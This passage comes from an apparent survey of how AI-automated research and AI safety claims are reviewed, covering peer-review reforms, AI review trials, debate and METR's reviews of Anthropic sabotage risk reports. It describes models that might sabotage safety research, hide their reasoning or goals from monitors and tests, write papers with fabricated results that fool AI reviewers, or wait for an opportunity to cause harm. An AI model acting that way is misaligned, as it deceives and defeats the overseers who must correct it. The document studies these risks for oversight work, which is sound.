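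Its organisers planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible schedule gives a basic fee of $100 plus $20 per page and doubles it for an excellent review. Reviewers get $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper:

| Review | Fee | Early bonus | Public abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, within three weeks | $500 | $100 | none | $600 |
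| Excellent, within two weeks | $1,000 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |

These sums would buy four and ten hours of work at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers in August. The organisers consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That argument is weaker for a paper that an agent wrote for a few dollars, though the value of knowing whether the result is true doesn't depend on the cost of producing the paper.

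The payment schedule rewards quality much more than speed, which seems sensible, but it relies on editors to recognise quality. Editors can tell whether a review is detailed and well argued more easily than they can tell what the reviewer missed, so the bonus may reward thorough-looking reviews more than accurate ones. The organisers say they will adjust or scrap the payments if they have perverse effects.

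For every accepted paper, a reviewer also writes a public abstract describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions. If the authors strongly object to the text and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper. This gives authors some power over criticism, but it also means that when a caveat is published, the authors have chosen not to withdraw the paper over it.

The organisers tried these ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference in the ILIAD series. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that publishing nine papers in an earlier volume took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned reviewers for that volume at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. For ODYSSEY, they offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a public abstract. The average cost was about $850 per paper.

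Reviewers submitted their first reviews promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies, and the payments didn't directly reward those answers. The conference deadline may also explain why the first reviews were prompt. The organisers had expected arguments over the public abstracts but saw very few. When they described these results, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme, and they had no unpaid group for comparison.

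The ODYSSEY abstracts contain information that an accept-or-reject decision would omit. In one, Daniel Herrmann warns that the theorems in a paper on decision theory depend on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another as copies. If reviewers listed such assumptions for every paper, someone assembling a safety case could see which papers share an assumption and would fail together if it were false. The lists would omit assumptions the reviewers hadn't noticed, but they would address the risk of shared failures, which better review of single papers does not.

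Public abstracts could also tell readers about useful disagreements that an average score would hide, such as when one reviewer finds a proof convincing and another doubts its premises. However, a single reviewer writes the abstract, and a different one might have emphasised other weaknesses. Neither the journal nor the conference has published a test of how closely different reviewers' abstracts would agree.

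The journal lets researchers nominate themselves to review papers that interest them, and an editor chooses among them. This should attract people with relevant knowledge, though they may also have strong opinions about the topic. For now, Riedel expects editors to reject low-quality submissions by hand before they reach reviewers, and considers it an open question how soon they will need automated tools. A reader suggested that authors put down a deposit, which would go to the reviewers if they judged the paper worthless. The organisers liked the idea but thought universities might find it suspicious.

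*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. The organisers had earlier hoped to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. As of December 2026, the journal lists four papers under review, which together have three of the nine reviewers they need.

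## Trials of review assisted or written by AI

People still do all the reading under reforms such as registered plans, structured forms and higher pay. Since late 2024, conferences have used language models for some of it, first to advise human reviewers and later to write whole reviews.

### AI that helps people review

At ICLR 2025, a language-model system read reviews and suggested how to improve them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected 22,467 reviews to receive suggestions and 22,364 to receive none. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system privately pointed out any vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks, or questions that the paper already answered. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. Some reviews needed no suggestions, and some suggestions failed automatic quality checks, so only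 18,946 of the selected reviews received any.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 revised reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. But these 100 came only from reviews whose authors had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to the trial's reviews as a whole, most of which weren't revised.

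The system mostly gave feedback on how reviewers expressed their criticisms, and its designers instructed it not to add new ones. It rarely flagged misreadings of a paper, because it had to prove them with a direct quotation. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with selected reviews and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers caught more errors, and an objection can become more specific and still be wrong.

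One reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI system suggested two example questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the review more useful to the authors, but the AI had written questions that appeared under the reviewer's name.

Authors can also use AI before anyone reviews their paper. Google gave authors at ICML and STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, a free report from its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). PAT splits a paper into segments, searches each one for errors and merges the findings. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* reports that 35% of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey said PAT had found a significant error in their theory that took over an hour to fix. At STOC, 12% of 124 authors said the same.

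Only 65% of the ICML authors and 56% of the STOC authors thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their own work well enough to dismiss a false alarm quickly, so giving them feedback is a sensible use for a tool that makes mistakes. However, PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions and only 857 authors answered, and those with a good experience may have been more willing to answer.

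AI assistance can also reduce the number of errors people find. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams* (Brodeur et al., 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results in social science. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work with minimal guidance. The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, while the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than the human-only teams'. The human-only teams also found more major errors than the others, 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams.

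The result for AI-led teams is out of date, because current agents are far better at running and debugging code. The result for AI-assisted teams may hold for longer, because it depends partly on how people behave when they have help. These teams may have spent time questioning ChatGPT instead of reading the code, or trusted its answer that the code was fine.

### Automation bias

The main risk of giving reviewers AI assistance is probably automation bias, the tendency to believe the AI too readily. Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to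 46%.

Reviewers of research have more time than radiologists and more material to check, so the effect on them may be smaller. But long papers and deadlines make it tempting to let the AI decide where to look.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 30% of serious errors and an AI catches 70%, independently of each other. If the reviewer reads the whole paper as carefully as they would alone and then adds the AI's findings, the two together catch 79% (1 − 0.7 × 0.3). If the reviewer only checks the AI's findings, they catch at most 70%. That could still be far more than 30%, so automation bias may look harmless on average.

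The harm comes from errors that the AI misses, of which the reviewer used to catch 30% and now catches none. In automated alignment research, the AI that reviews a paper may resemble the one that wrote it and miss the same errors, so these could be the errors that most need a human reader.

As a precaution, reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. This keeps the two opinions separate but saves no human time, so a developer that uses AI to review more papers will be under pressure to skip this step.

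### What people thought of AI reviews

Some reviewers already let AI write entire reviews without permission. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, estimates that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, according to the paper on PAT. AAAI tried AI reviews openly at its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each.

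The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Each AI review was labelled and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject.

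Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. They rated the AI reviews lower on the other three, judging that these reviews dwelt more on minor issues, contained more technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful advice.

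The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. Authors filled in about two thirds of the questionnaires on human reviews but less than a third of those on AI reviews. An author may resent a reviewer who gave their paper a low score, and the AI gave no scores. Committee members also favoured the AI reviews, but less strongly. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and answering was voluntary.

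Among committee members, 47% said the AI review had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. If they judged this correctly, few of them were deferring to the AI, but the AI reviews can't have improved many decisions either, at least not through the people who answered.

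In written comments, respondents most often complained that AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance. They also complained about the reviews' length. The survey is weak evidence of accuracy, because a review that looks thorough can be popular and still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

### Matching human decisions

Another way to assess an AI reviewer is to compare its decisions with a conference's. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer that writes five reviews of a paper and bases its decision on all of them. Yamada and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers and compared the results with the agreement between the two human committees at NeurIPS 2021.

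They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers the reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers it would also reject.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

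The 2025 papers are the better test because they came out after the model's training data ended. On those, the automated reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee, but its rates of false acceptance and false rejection are nearly the reverse of the committee's. Suppose a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 papers. At these rates, a second human committee would accept 120 of the 250 and about 128 of the other 750. The automated reviewer would accept about 208 of the 250 and 390 of the other 750.

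A developer who wants to keep bad results out should worry more about the 390 than about the balanced accuracy. Raising the score needed for acceptance would reduce that number, but the reviewer would also reject more of the papers the conference accepted.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) counted comments rather than using scores. They paired strong papers with weak ones, judging strength by citations, awards or review scores. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. But the papers in each pair were far apart in strength. In one set, the strong papers were the most highly cited and the weak ones were rejected papers that never appeared elsewhere. Even the strong papers received about 16 comments each, compared with 22 for the weak ones.

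Human decisions are also a poor standard for soundness. A model could match them perfectly by learning what reviewers like and which errors they tend to overlook.

### Catching known errors

For a more direct test, Biswas and colleagues made 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's AAAI proceedings, each with one planted flaw. A language model given a single prompt found 43% of the flaws, and the full AAAI system found 64%. The full system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). Its stage for examining significance had found 53% of those flaws, but the final review left some of them out.

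Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026), and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). Google also tested PAT on errors that nobody had planted, using 29 faulty equations and proofs from the SPOT collection.

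| Test | Best single system | Several systems pooled | Did the test measure false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, AI papers | 64% | – | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 72% | 83% | No |
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% | No |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | – | Yes |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | – | Yes |
| PAT, real errors in mathematics and computer science | 90% | – | No |

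These rates are far above the roughly 30% BMJ reviewers achieved, but the papers and errors differed, and none of these tests compared the AI systems with human reviewers. Newer models have come out since, so current rates are probably higher.

The choice of model matters a great deal. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points. Tools helped where they supplied something the model lacked. For example, the study's own reviewer, Skepthical, downloads the papers an author cites and checks their contents. It caught 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training already covered the literature.

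Two small open models trained for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Its small size may be the main reason it did so badly, but its results still show that a model can learn the style of a conference review without learning to find errors.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review unaltered copies, and most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. However, other language models decided whether many of the objections were false, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical ones, so an independent check by people would be more convincing.

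Even correct comments take time to read. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. If a person needed five minutes to check each comment, checking them all would take more than four hours per paper, as long as a full human review. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates. Pooling their comments catches more errors, but somebody has to separate the comments that identify real errors from the rest. When Nguyen and colleagues let the public use one of their systems, users complained most often about false alarms and trivial comments.

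In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors picked favourable results, so a careful reviewer would have asked. AI-written research could easily have the same gap, for example if an agent reports its best method and leaves out 149 failed attempts.

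### Unstable scores and convincing bad papers

An AI reviewer can give the same paper different scores across repeated reviews. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, who had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

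Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, though Voss presents falling short of it as a basic failure. A model that gives its usual score 94.5% of the time has only about a 57% chance of doing so ten times in a row (0.945^10). Scores also stayed within one point across all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers, and two human reviewers of the same paper often differ by much more than that.

*APRES* (2026) reports that AI review committees were also more consistent than the NeurIPS committees. Its AI judge's task was easier, because it only compared two papers and already had reviews of both. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since ten runs of one model may all make the same mistake.

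Averaging more runs also does not correct a model that scores papers too generously. In one test on 230 papers, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) used a fixed pass mark of 6. The model's verdicts barely agreed with the true ones, and kappa stayed at about 0.05 however many runs were averaged. Moving the pass mark so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.29.

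A pass mark that works for one model may not work for the next. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines how verdicts change between model versions and advises against treating AI scores as stable measurements of quality. It recommends tracking the model version and testing the pass mark before relying on it. This is especially important for fully automated journals, such as Mirror, because they have no human reviewer to notice if a new model is more lenient. Such a journal could keep a private set of sound and flawed papers and test every new version on them.

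A more serious weakness is that bad papers can persuade AI reviewers. In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write convincing papers with fabricated results, and AI reviewers accepted many of them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. This suggests that people should read an AI reviewer's comments as well as its score, or that a paper should automatically go to a person if the AI reviewer raises any serious concern.

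### Judging conceptual arguments

Most of these tests concern specific errors, such as a wrong number or a contradiction. LMCA, the dataset of rated conceptual arguments, tests judgement instead. A model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', with a ceiling of about 85.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported scores on an index that combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, still well below the estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and they loosely expected LMCA to start saturating about a year after the report.

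A model that reached the ceiling would predict these experts' ratings about as well as anyone could. Since one person rated nearly all the arguments, it would also reproduce that person's blind spots.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, by training it on the expert ratings. Before training, the model overrated bad arguments, especially those written by other models. Of the critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or below, it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score.

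The model may have mistaken fluent writing for good reasoning. The comparison may also have been uneven. The dataset's creators had used AI judges to filter the model-written critiques, so the bad ones that passed the filter may have been unusually good at fooling a model. The comparison is also small, with 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones.

Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. The main measure was a weighted rate of how often the judge ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order. In a longer run on one split of the data, this error fell from 0.111 to 0.053 after training on only 262 critiques. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model hadn't just memorised particular phrases.

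This is encouraging, because experts can produce a few hundred ratings within weeks. But the largest gains were in rejecting very weak critiques, which people can also do fairly easily. Using such a judge to train other models will be a harder test, because the training will reward arguments that the judge overrates. The researchers expect this to be a major challenge.

### Critique, debate and arbitration

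A developer may eventually need to judge work by a model that is more capable than any available reviewer. Several methods try to reduce how much the judge has to decide by having AI systems argue about the work.

In the simplest form of AI-assisted review, one model produces a piece of work, a critique model lists possible faults, and a person checks each one. This helps if checking a fault is easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer might never think to look for leaked test questions, but could confirm a leak in minutes once the critique model flagged the file.

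McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. People inserted bugs into code and then rated the model's critiques, partly on whether the critiques caught those bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the model wrote more complete critiques than people alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model alone.

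This result looks more promising than that of the reproducibility trial, where teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors. The difference may be partly because the critic was trained for the task and pointed to specific lines of code, whereas ChatGPT was a general assistant that the teams had to work out how to use.

A critic can also be wrong or misleading, and a weak judge may not be able to tell. Debate adds an opponent:

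1. The judge poses a question with two possible answers, such as whether leaked test questions explain a rise in a model's score.
2. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers.
3. Each attacks the weakest part of the other's case, which narrows the dispute to a smaller point, such as whether a particular file was in the training data.
4. The judge decides who is right about that point. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward.

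Debate between AI models rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 48% to 76% when weaker models were the judges, and from 60% to 88% when people were.

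The judges in that experiment mainly lacked information, and the debaters could supply it by quoting the story. Reviewers of alignment research may have all the information and still not know what it implies. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. On tasks without such a text, the results were mixed compared with letting the judges answer alone.

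In AI arbitration, another model settles disagreements between AI reviewers, so a person sees only one verdict or the few cases that remain in doubt. Zubeldia and colleagues used such a process to decide whether reviews had caught the planted errors:

1. Three models from different companies each read the review and a description of the error, then voted.
2. If they disagreed or were unsure, one model looked again with the full paper in front of it.
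3. Its verdict could confirm or overturn the majority.

The three models were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and the second look overturned only 2.7%. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because the model that took the second look was one of the original three, and Zubeldia and colleagues compared the process with a human judge on only one paper. Matching a comment to a known error is also much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar objection is correct. When a dispute is about a calculation, running the code is a better way to settle it than getting another opinion.

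Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods like these can solve the problem for overall safety assessments. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones. A debate about a model's honesty might depend on whether its behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour when it has real power. If people systematically misjudge that, debaters trained to win will learn to exploit the mistake.

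The judge also has to combine the answers from separate debates. After ten debates, a judge might correctly conclude that each of ten papers gives some evidence of safety, but the strength of the combined evidence depends on which assumptions the papers share. A good debater could point out a shared assumption, which would improve on reviewing the papers one at a time. The judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, and then how strong the evidence from all ten papers is together.

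## Reviews of whole safety claims

After reviewers have checked the individual papers, someone still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. AI companies have started to publish their reasoning for some of these decisions and to let outsiders check it.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, estimated the risk that Claude Opus 4 and similar models would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by ruining safety experiments or planting weaknesses in code. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Their report works much like a safety case, with a claim, an argument, evidence and stated doubts. This table simplifies one strand of it:

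| Part | In the case for Claude Opus 4 | What a reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage | Whether the claim covers every way people use the model, and what "very unlikely" means |
| Argument | Serious sabotage takes complex planning, and the model can't do that without writing out its reasoning, which monitors would notice | Whether some sabotage is simple enough to need no written plan |
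| Evidence | The model can't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when testers tell it to | Whether a dangerous model would have produced different results |
| Stated doubts | Training may have taught the model to leave some of its reasoning unwritten | Whether other doubts are missing, and how much each one matters |

A reviewer could find every part of a safety claim convincing and still have no grounds for calling a catastrophe very unlikely, because small doubts about the parts can add up. Suppose the conclusion holds only if three supporting claims are all true, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is then between 5% and 15%, depending on how much the doubts overlap.

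### METR's review of the 2025 report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began its official review of a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that Anthropic had never penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception. To check the answers, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. METR had done only one interview when it published the review, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

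METR assessed 16 claims, including the overall conclusion. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It had three significant objections:

- The model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down.
- The model might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thought.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

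The most important change came after METR asked for details about Anthropic's initial answer that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, which would weaken the argument in the table. Anthropic revised parts of the report as a result. Outside review can therefore correct mistakes by a company's own staff about facts that a safety claim depends on.

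The number of significant issues fell from six in an earlier version of the review to three in the published one, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to nine. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more issues than the difference between the totals.

METR had to accept a good deal that it couldn't verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

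### Reviews in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the reasoning.

| METR's verdicts | 2025 report | Opus 4.6 report, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Claims assessed | 16 | 15 |
| Agreed | 14 | 9 |
| Mostly agreed | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
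| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |

The comparison is rough because the two reports make different claims and METR may have become stricter. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

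Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The company reported that none of them thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. At first, however, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them, but had too little information to tell how much.

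Anthropic also told METR privately about faults in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. That was mildly reassuring about the model, but the faults made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in other experiments.

In a separate review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

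METR was partly reassured because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks after its release without a major incident, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research. This is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release one. A model waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm could also go weeks without an incident.

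METR later examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

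The assessment still gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two and that the company thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

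METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three of its reviews of the company's reports. It may have been right each time, but if every model so far has been safe enough, a reviewer who approved everything would have the same record. Evidence of how reviewers handle a bad safety case has to come from elsewhere.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as independent adviser and supported the result.

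Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, in which leaking fuel met a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

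Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork.

The Nimrod inquiry shows that a reviewer can be formally independent and still do almost no checking. It provides little evidence about how well careful reviewers spot subtle errors, since the independent adviser hadn't read the reports. It also can't be used to estimate how often safety cases fail, because the inquiry was held only after the aircraft crashed. METR clearly did much more checking, asking more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report alone. But METR also based some of its confidence on a record without accidents. It said so openly, so readers can decide how much that record is worth.

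Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short and easy to understand. That will be hard if automated researchers supply thousands of papers as evidence. A reviewer would have to rely on summaries, and a faulty summary could hide an open hazard as effectively as BAE's presentation did.

### Methods for judging a safety case

Anthropic and METR both called the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". One reader might take that to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, so reviewers could agree on the wording while their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Asking reviewers for probabilities would reveal such differences.

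Researchers can also score a reviewer's probabilities once the outcomes are known. A reviewer might give a 20% chance that a model will pass a certain hacking test, and someone can then run the test. After many such predictions, researchers can check whether events the reviewer gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. But reviewers can't learn in this way whether the risk of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%. Even after 100 comparable models, they would expect only one catastrophe if the risk were 1%, and probably none if it were 0.1%.

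**Delphi rounds.** The Delphi method collects estimates from a group without letting senior or forceful members dominate:

1. Each reviewer privately estimates the chance that a claim is false and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates and reasons without names.
3. Each reviewer privately revises their estimate.
4. The group repeats this until the estimates settle, and the facilitator reports how far apart they still are.

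Anthropic's staff survey could have used these safeguards. According to METR, the company followed up with the five people who had given worrying answers. In a Delphi round, the other 11 would also have had to read those five people's reasons and reconsider their own answers.

Separate groups might settle on different answers, as the NIH's grant panels did, even if their members are anonymous to each other. Two Delphi groups would therefore be a better test than a single large one.

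In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of all the experts in a Delphi process. The process estimated confidence in the basic claims of a safety case about cyberattacks. Using models makes it cheap and easy to repeat, but the models may share blind spots. The researchers found confidence difficult to quantify, though trying to do so helped improve the safety case.

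**Searching for defeaters.** Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 in 2020 as a stricter way to write and review safety cases. Authors and reviewers must look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or an argument might not work. For each defeater, the authors must show that it is wrong, change the system or the claim, or record it as a remaining doubt. They also keep a record of the defeaters they have answered, so that later reviewers can see what they considered.

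Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how much more likely each piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the 2025 report, Anthropic cited Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks as evidence that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR objected that a model could be highly capable and still be easy to jailbreak. If jailbreaks would work about equally well on reliable and unreliable models, their success provides almost no evidence of whether a model is reliable.

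The method gives reviewers a clear job, and it might have prompted someone to ask about the Nimrod's open hazards. But people can only record defeaters they think of, so the method would miss a mistaken belief that authors and reviewers share.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts influence others and a table of probabilities for each. For an AI model, one fact might be whether it recognises when it is being tested, with arrows to the results of ten different tests. If reviewers become more confident that it does, the network reduces the weight of all ten results at once, so reviewers don't count correlated results as independent evidence.

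In the Opus 4.6 review, METR found a dependence of this kind without a network. Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, and its arguments about three of them relied on the same assessment of the model's behaviour. METR thought the assessment was not sensitive enough, which weakened all three arguments. This is encouraging, because Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers will overlook such connections. But Anthropic had written the report as a single argument, and connections between thousands of separate papers would be harder to see.

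Bayesian networks also need many probabilities. If one yes-or-no fact depends on ten others, its table needs 2^10, or 1,024, unless the reviewers make simplifying assumptions. For a new kind of AI, most of these would be guesses. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, including Bayesian networks. They found little evidence that these methods work in practice and showed that the methods can give implausible results. Drawing the network may still be worthwhile, because it makes reviewers state which pieces of evidence depend on one another.

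### How closely assessors agree

There is very little data on how closely independent assessors of the same safety case agree, and the METR reviews provide none. Nothing like the NeurIPS experiments exists for safety cases of AI models.

The staff survey shows that a unanimous final answer can follow a lot of initial disagreement. If the 11 employees who didn't give a worrying answer all said no at first, two randomly chosen respondents would have agreed 54% of the time. After the follow-up, any two would have agreed. This is only weak evidence about reviews of whole safety cases, because the survey covered one question at one company and respondents were judging a model's ability.

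Anthropic could easily have collected better data. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the 2025 report and the Opus 4.6 report, but METR received drafts of the internal reviews. Had the teams worked separately, comparing their lists of objections would have given a rough estimate of how many problems both had missed:

estimated total = (problems found by A × problems found by B) / problems found by both

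If one team finds 12 real problems and the other finds 10, with four in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate will be too low if some problems are hard for everyone to notice, as they were in the medical experiments. Even so, a small overlap would be a clear warning that one review isn't enough.

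### Who reviews, and on what terms

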